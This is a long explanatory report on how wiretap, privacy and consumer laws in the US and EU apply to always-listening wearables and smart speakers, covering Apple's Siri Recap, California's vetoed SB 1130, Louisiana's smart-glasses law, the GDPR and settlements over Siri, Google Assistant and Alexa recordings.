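Error rates depend on how errors are defined as much as on how they are measured. A company might want to show, with 95% confidence, that its siren detector gives fewer than one false alarm a year in a typical home. If false alarms occur at a steady rate f per hour, the chance of none in N hours is e^(−fN), which falls to 5% when fN is about 3. The company therefore needs three years of device time without a false alarm, or 26,280 hours, which it could collect from 100 homes in 11 days. Anyone could check the result, because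 whether a siren was sounding is a matter of fact.

No comparable test exists for a "useful remark", because people disagree strongly about which remarks are useful. A company could report how often owners dismiss each type of remark, which would be better than nothing, but owners may dismiss a remark only because they are busy. The company would also have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model.

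An assistant could still include a warning function that meets all four conditions. The siren detector would need its own permission and its own short buffer of sound, and it would pass nothing to the software that writes suggestions. The owner could then leave warnings on and switch everything else off. Software updates would have to preserve this separation, because companies may be tempted to advertise through a speaker that people keep on for fire warnings.

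## Laws and court cases on listening and recording

The EU has rules limiting driver monitoring, but no similar rule covers a watch that summarizes conversations. Courts have to apply statutes written with wiretaps and tape recorders in mind, and they have barely begun to do so.

### Who has to agree

US federal law lets a person record a conversation she takes part in, and lets an outsider record one if a participant has agreed beforehand. National Law Review's *Apple's Siri Recap and the Rise of Ambient AI* notes that this permission does not apply if the purpose is criminal or tortious. About a dozen states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records or intercepts it (all-party consent). The *Wiretapping Toolkit* (2024) from IAB, an advertising industry body, lists 14. Counts differ partly because some states treat phone calls and face-to-face talk differently.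 Oregon, for example, lets one party record a call but generally requires that everyone in a face-to-face conversation be told.

The federal rule protects only someone who is in the conversation or has the agreement of someone who is. When Cox's watch summarized what a barista and other customers said to each other, Cox was not part of those conversations, and nobody in them had agreed. A wearer in that position can't rely on one-party consent anywhere in the country.

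The wearer would need a different defense. Federal law protects speech only when the speaker expects not to be intercepted and the circumstances justify that expectation. That justification is doubtful at a café counter, but much less so for a phone call in another room of a private home, which the watch also picked up. The wearer could still argue that he never intended to intercept that call, since the law covers only intentional interception. A standing permission complicates this argument for both sides, because he chose to let the watch listen but did not choose to listen to that call.

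### Summaries without recordings

Apple says that Siri Recap creates no audio recording. In September, lawyers in several all-party-consent states told Bloomberg that this might not be enough to comply with the law, according to Los Angeles Times' *Apple’s always-listening watch features test eavesdropping laws* (2026). Whether it is enough depends on what each statute forbids.

| Law | Forbidden act | Speech it covers |
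|---|---|---|
| Federal | Acquiring the contents of a conversation with a device | Speech that the speaker justifiably expects nobody to intercept |
| California | Using an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record | Confidential conversations |
| Massachusetts | Secretly hearing or secretly recording with a device | Almost any speech, private or not |
| New Hampshire | Acquiring or recording the contents with a device | Speech that the speaker justifiably expects nobody to intercept |

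Apple's argument is weakest in New Hampshire. The statute lists acquiring a conversation and recording it as alternatives, so a person can violate it without making a recording. A participant who does either without everyone's consent commits a misdemeanor, and an outsider can face a felony charge.

Federal law also refers to acquiring the contents of a conversation, which it defines to include any information about the conversation's substance or meaning. The title and key points that Siri Recap produces seem to fit that definition. A defendant could argue that software acquired them and no person heard the conversation. In a similar case in 2013, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit over Gmail proceed even though Google's software, not its staff, had scanned the messages. The ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, and it concerned email rather than speech.

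The outcome in Massachusetts is harder to predict. It is not clear that someone who reads a summary has "heard" the conversation, and a court would have to decide whether a few seconds of sound in a protected buffer is a recording. In 2024 the state's highest court found the same statute ambiguous when applied to website tracking and resolved the ambiguity in the defendants' favor. Joe Simons, a defense lawyer in Boston, told Bloomberg that he expected a case about the watch to have no precedent.

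The word "secretly" also matters there. The same court ruled in 2021 that a mayor who knew an interviewer was recording him had no claim, even though the interviewer had lied about who he was. So a wearer who tells the table that her watch is taking notes probably complies with the law, even if her guests object. If she says nothing, the law may protect even people talking in a café, because it has no exception for speech that others could overhear.

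The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis of a bill on wearable devices, quotes the state's existing legal definition of a confidential conversation. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it confined to the parties, unless the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. This would cover a patient's talk with her doctor but not a chat in a queue.

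This test is somewhat circular, because people's reasonable expectations depend on which devices are common. If millions of watches take notes and everybody knows it, a defendant can argue that nobody should expect otherwise. As the watches became more common, the statute would give less protection to people who don't wear them.

California's supreme court addressed the defense that people are free to remember what they hear in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985). A woman had asked a lawyer to listen on an extension phone while she talked to her estranged husband. The court distinguished between repeating a conversation afterward and letting an unannounced listener, human or mechanical, hear it as it happens. The case concerned a different section of the same privacy law, but a plaintiff could use the distinction to argue that Siri Recap on a watch hears a dinner conversation as it happens, unlike a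 wearer who writes it up later from memory.

Lawyers elsewhere disagreed. Phil Lauer in Pennsylvania thought the watch "very close to being legal" because no individual receives the audio, though he could see the argument against it. Mark Blair in Seattle thought that a wearer who makes no announcement commits a crime, even if the watch later deletes everything. Washington's statute treats consent as given when someone announces the recording to everyone in the conversation in a reasonably effective way. If the conversation is to be recorded, the announcement must be recorded too. A device that keeps no audio could never meet that condition, which shows that legislators wrote the statute with a tape recorder in mind.

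Live Rewind raises a narrower question, because consent has to come before an interception and its chime sounds only afterward.

### Is the software another listener?

A separate group of lawsuits concerns whether the company behind an AI note-taker counts as a participant's tool or as an outsider listening in. The law firm Paul Hastings describes a case in federal court in California against Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. The plaintiffs allege that Otter's bot joined without consent and that the company used the conversations to improve its own products, which would make it a third party with its own interests.

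Federal judges in California have used two tests for this. Some ask whether the company used the conversation for its own purposes, and others ask whether it was able to. In 2025 a judge applied the second test to Google software that analyzes customer-service calls and let the case proceed. The choice of test matters for the new devices because a company that can read conversations but promises not to has a defense only under the first. If Apple really can't read what reaches its Private Cloud Compute servers, it has a good defense under either. Technical limits on access could therefore help a company legally, but somebody would have to prove in court that they work.

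A federal court in Illinois took a different approach in January 2026 in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which a patient complained that an AI service had analyzed her call to her dentist's office without her consent. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the court found no violation of the federal Wiretap Act because the arrangement fell within an exception for the ordinary course of business. That exception gives little help to someone whose watch records a conversation at dinner.

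A court could clear the company and still hold the wearer responsible. According to the trade site Attorney at Work, wiretap law applies to the person who sets up the recording, so a lawyer whose bot joins every meeting automatically could be liable for all of them. Apple advises customers to follow local law, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Watch Sparks Privacy Fears as New AI Feature 'Siri Recap'*. That seems hard for an ordinary owner to do when the lawyers disagree. Colin Zick, a Boston privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg he would treat the feature as an interception and ask permission. He noted that Zoom no longer lets users save automatically generated meeting captions, and took this as a sign that Zoom has the same concern.

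National Law Review gives companies much the same advice, because their employees can't analyze the law of several states before every conversation. It suggests giving clear notice and getting everyone's agreement before any AI processes a conversation that people reasonably expect to be private. It also qualifies Apple's assurance that there is no recording for anyone to demand. There is no audio to demand, but a saved summary is a record that the other side in a lawsuit can ask for, even if nobody in the conversation wrote or checked it.

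### California's attempt to define the device

Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 1130 in February 2026 because, in her view, California's laws assume that people can see a recording device. Legislators changed the bill's definitions repeatedly before both chambers passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. It is the most detailed attempt so far to regulate wearable recorders.

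The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), would have made it a crime to use a wearable recording device to capture sound or video of another person without explicit consent in any part of a shop or office where that person could reasonably expect privacy. It would also have made it a crime to switch off or cover a device's recording indicator. Either crime could have brought a fine of up to $1,500, a year in jail, or both. From January 1, 2028, the bill would have banned making or selling such devices in the state without a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. Anyone who knowingly broke the sales rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

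The bill defined a "wearable recording device" as anything designed to be worn on or attached to the body, rather than held, that could record sound or video or transmit it to another device or the internet. It excluded police body cameras, headsets that employers issue to staff, and "traditional" wireless headphones. It defined "capture" as collecting sound or video and either storing it or transmitting it to another person. Temporary processing didn't count if the device neither stored the sound nor passed it to anyone else.

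No court will ever apply these definitions, but they would probably have sorted the current devices like this:

| Device | Wearable recording device? | Capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's glasses, filming | Yes | Yes |
| Apple Watch, making a voice memo | Yes | Yes |
| Apple Watch, running Siri Recap | Yes | Probably not, since it keeps no sound and sends Apple only text |
| Amazon's Bee bracelet | Yes | Probably, since it sends audio to Amazon |
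| Phone recording from a shirt pocket | No | Yes |

The bill would thus have treated the bracelet and the watch differently because one sends sound to a company and the other sends words. If a doctor wore either device, a summary of a patient's drinking would end up on the doctor's phone. The definition has some value because it rewards companies for not sending audio, but it ignores what the wearer learns.

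Leaving out phones is also odd. Someone could secretly record a changing room with the phone in his pocket, and the new offense would not have applied to him, though older ones might.

The bill exempted hearing aids, communication devices and any other assistive technology that helps a disabled person with daily life. A blind man could have worn camera glasses into a clinic to read a form without asking everyone's permission. The exemption depended on what he used the glasses for, so someone using the same pair for another purpose would have needed consent. But the exemption applied only to the criminal section. The rule on selling devices used the same definition without the exemption, so the maker of a hearing aid that can send sound to a phone would apparently still have had to add a light or a beep. A beep would reveal the wearer's disability to people nearby.

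### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Consumer Reports supported the bill, along with Oakland Privacy, California Civil Liberties Advocacy and the state's labor federation. Its letter described a woman who noticed during a bikini wax that the technician was wearing Meta's glasses. The technician said they were off, but the customer had no way to check. The letter also said that people offer to disable the glasses' recording light for as little as $60. The labor federation was concerned that "food influencers" film waiters and shop staff without asking. One such video, from a restaurant in Victorville, drew two million views.

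The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's restaurant association and two technology groups opposed the bill. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis of the June version, they objected that restaurant headsets would count as recording devices and that prosecutors might say a manufacturer "operates" every device it sells. Legislators answered both objections in the final text, which excludes employers' headsets and protects manufacturers from liability merely for making the device. The final text also removes individuals' right to sue for a violation. This was a loss for supporters, since the committee had counted on private lawsuits worth at least $5,000 per violation.

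The same letter raised a problem that no amendment solved. If a patient films a card game with a relative in a waiting room and catches another patient in the background, her guilt depends on whether that stranger could reasonably expect privacy there, and the bill didn't say. The opponents had a fair point about criminal penalties, which ought to give people clear warning. A civil fine, or a list of protected rooms such as treatment rooms and changing areas, would have answered much of their objection.

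Newsom agreed that the problem was real. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) quotes his message that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response". He objected that the bill's broad definition could include "certain smartwatches or other worn devices widely used in public spaces", as Engadget's *Newsom vetoes smart glasses privacy bill* reports. He was right that it included watches, but the consent rule wouldn't have affected the owner of a watch that only counted steps or detected sirens, because such a watch wouldn't have captured anything in the bill's sense. The breadth mattered more to manufacturers, because the duty to fit an indicator depended on what a device could do, whether or not its owner used that function.

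Newsom also argued that California already bans recording confidential conversations and recording people where they expect privacy. Those laws only partly overlap with SB 1130. According to the committee's analysis, the existing law on secret filming requires a concealed camera and a person in some state of undress, and Consumer Reports doubted that glasses worn in plain sight would count as concealed. No law the committee listed requires a recording light or prohibits disabling one. Existing law does cover confidential conversations, and its fine of up to $2,500 is higher than the one SB 1130 proposed, as CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026) shows. The rules on recording lights were the new part, and Newsom could have asked for a bill that contained little else. When Sataua asked whether he would sign a narrower bill, his office said the message "speaks for itself".

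The last votes on the bill were 29 to 10 in the Senate and 57 to 14 in the Assembly. Both yes counts were just above the two-thirds needed to override a veto (27 and 54), though overrides are rare.

### Defining the device by its shape or its disguise

Louisiana enacted a much narrower definition. Its bill began as an all-party consent rule and ended as a notice requirement, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update to its in-person recording* (2026). The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 965* (2026), in force since August 1, bars a participant in a direct conversation from intentionally using "a wearable eyeglass recording device" to video and record or transcribe it unless everyone has been specifically told.

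Limiting the law to eyeglasses avoids Newsom's objection, because the term is clear, but it also leaves out watches, bracelets and pendants. The law covers transcription, which SB 1130's reference to "sound or video" left doubtful. It is unclear whether the law covers glasses that transcribe without filming, because "video and record or transcribe" can be read either way.

The exceptions remove much of the law's remaining coverage. It doesn't apply in the wearer's own home, workplace or car, to background capture in public, or to anyone recording a conversation he isn't part of. The state's older surveillance law has to handle that last case. A claimant must also prove actual damages. A woman whom a stranger films in a bar and ridicules online may be able to do that, but a dinner guest who merely resents the glasses can't. The workplace exception would cover a doctor in her own clinic, but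 *This Encounter is Being Recorded* (Tran, 2026) explains that a second law, Act 649, deals with medical visits.

A Pennsylvania bill would require smart glasses to show a visible indicator when recording, but would not require consent. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording* describes the bill as covering all smart glasses made, sold or used in the state. A House committee advanced it in October, and Sataua reports that it would also stop the glasses from using biometric data to identify anyone but the user. Meta's glasses already flash a white light when they film for the wearer's gallery, and the newer ones shut off the camera if something covers the light. A law like this would mainly affect less careful manufacturers and keep Meta from removing the light.

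German telecommunications law has long prohibited devices that look like ordinary objects and can record or transmit people's private speech unnoticed. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency used this law to ban My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and a wireless connection, and told parents to destroy the ones they owned. Later that year it banned children's watches that let parents listen in remotely, which some parents were using to follow lessons at school. This approach addresses bystanders' complaint better than a list of body parts does, because people are bothered that a recording watch looks like an ordinary one. The approach gives less guidance once everyone knows that watches can listen.

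### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes information about an identifiable person to have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. This rule doesn't depend on how a device is defined. It covers transcripts and summaries as well as recordings, so the American dispute over the missing audio file hardly arises.

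The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, which probably covers a wearer who uses summaries of her own family dinners to jog her memory. The exemption would not cover the British clinician's European counterpart, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath outside. It also doesn't protect companies that supply the means of processing the data. Arranging not to see the data may not help them, since the same court held in 2018 that an organization can share responsibility for processing data without having access to it.

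The older ePrivacy Directive requires a user's consent for storing information on their device or gaining access to information there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied both laws to voice assistants in 2021 guidelines. Under the directive, a company needs no separate consent to carry out a spoken request, but it does need consent to use the voice data for something else, such as building a profile. The board also said that a company that learns speech has activated an assistant by accident should check whether it has a legal basis for keeping the data, and delete it if not.

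This comes closer than any American statute to giving the user's command legal significance. A request justifies no more than the processing needed to answer it. But the directive requires only the user's consent, so it doesn't protect a colleague across the table, who has to rely on the GDPR.

Under the board's guidelines on the directive's technical scope, final since 2024, software that processes information inside the device and keeps the result there doesn't gain access to that information in the directive's sense. It does gain access if the device sends the result to a server. The rule therefore covers an app that sends a condensed transcript from the phone to a server, however short the transcript is, but not a siren detector that keeps its results on the watch.

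The EU's AI Act adds little about listening as such. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It also bans systems that infer the emotions of workers or students from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, whoever uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. A bracelet that judged an employee's stress from her tone could break the ban. One that drew the same conclusion from her words, as Bee did when it listed Nguyen's "active stressors", would not, because text isn't biometric data, even though the information would be just as personal.

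Apple will not offer Siri Recap and Live Rewind in the EU at first, and it has given no reason. Both features require the new version of Siri, which will also be unavailable there at first on the phone and the watch, so their absence is not evidence that European law forbids them.

### What companies have paid

The largest cases so far concern assistants that people bought expecting them to wait for a command.

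| Case | Allegation | Sum | Other terms | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, class action | Recorded private talk after false activations, and used it for advertising | $95 million | Up to $20 per device; Apple to confirm it had deleted older recordings | Denied |
| Google Assistant, class action | The same | $68 million | Payments to device buyers and people recorded by mistake | Denied |
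| Alexa, US government | Kept children's recordings indefinitely and failed to honor parents' deletion requests | $25 million | Delete certain recordings and inactive child accounts; limits on using such data | Denied |

The Siri case began in August 2019, weeks after a contractor told The Guardian that accidental activations regularly captured sensitive conversations. MacRumors' *Apple Facing Lawsuit for 'Unlawful and Intentional' Recording of Confidential Siri Requests* (2019) reports that the plaintiffs relied on California's all-party consent rule, arguing that owners had not consented to recording without a "Hey Siri". Under this argument, the wake word, which engineers designed as a convenience, also determines whether an owner has legally consented.

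No court decided whether the theory was right. The part about advertising is particularly weak. In *I still don’t think companies serve you ads based on spying*, Willison (2025) argues that Apple would have had to pass snippets of sound to advertisers almost instantly, against its own commercial interest. He also argues that people remember the one advertisement that matches a conversation and forget the rest. He accepts the other part of the theory, that Apple kept snippets from around the wake word and sometimes had people check them without telling users, and calls it bad.

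The $95 million was a weak deterrent, equal to about nine hours of Apple's profit by Willison's estimate. Owners waited until 2025 to claim their $20, and the publicity seems to have worked faster. Apple stopped the human review within a week of The Guardian's report, according to Scientific American, and soon promised to keep no audio by default and to have people review recordings only if the owner opted in.

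The Alexa case, which the government settled in 2023, shows the limits of requiring a command before a machine listens. Children had generally spoken to the device on purpose. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department objected to what Amazon did afterward, including keeping written transcripts when parents had asked it to delete recordings. They could act because a federal law protects the data of children under 13. Adults in the United States have no general equivalent, so their protection depends largely on what a company has promised them.

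### Speaking without being asked

Laws about unrequested speech mostly concern who is calling and what they are selling. Since 1991 the Telephone Consumer Protection Act has barred artificial or prerecorded voice calls to American homes unless the person called has agreed or the call is for an emergency, though regulators have added some exemptions. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The person called can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires consent for marketing calls made by automated calling machines.

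The American law on robocalls requires prior permission except in emergencies, and a rule for speakers that talk unprompted might look similar. The law doesn't cover these speakers because they don't place calls. Their owners also chose to have them at home, whereas people don't choose to get robocalls.

European consumer law bans persistent and unwanted sales approaches by telephone, email or "other remote media", and a regulator could argue that this includes a smart speaker that keeps suggesting purchases. The ban would not cover unprompted remarks that aren't selling anything, such as a comment on the owner's bedtime.

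The US Supreme Court has ruled on unwanted messages in other settings. In 1952 it allowed a Washington transit company to play radio programs, including commercials, to passengers who couldn't avoid hearing them. In 1970 it upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them mail, reasoning that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient at home. Both rulings suggest that a household may refuse a speaker's remarks, but neither settled which member of the household decides. A husband who dislikes his wife's talking speaker has no obvious legal remedy, and neither does a guest, though the guest can leave.

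A legislature restricting unprompted speech would have to be careful about singling out subjects. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an exception to the robocall ban for collectors of government debt because it favored one kind of message, but left the general ban in place. A rule against unprompted sales talk might survive, since American courts give advertising less protection than other speech. A rule against unprompted political talk would be much harder to defend, even though concern about persuasion is one of the better reasons for a limit.

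Some recent laws require chatbots to interrupt users unprompted, much as EU law requires cars to warn drowsy drivers. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York requires a similar reminder for users of any age. California's law excludes ordinary smart speakers that respond to voice commands and don't build a relationship with the user. A proactive speaker that remembers its owner's troubles and asks about them in the morning may lose that exclusion, and would then have to give the reminders too.
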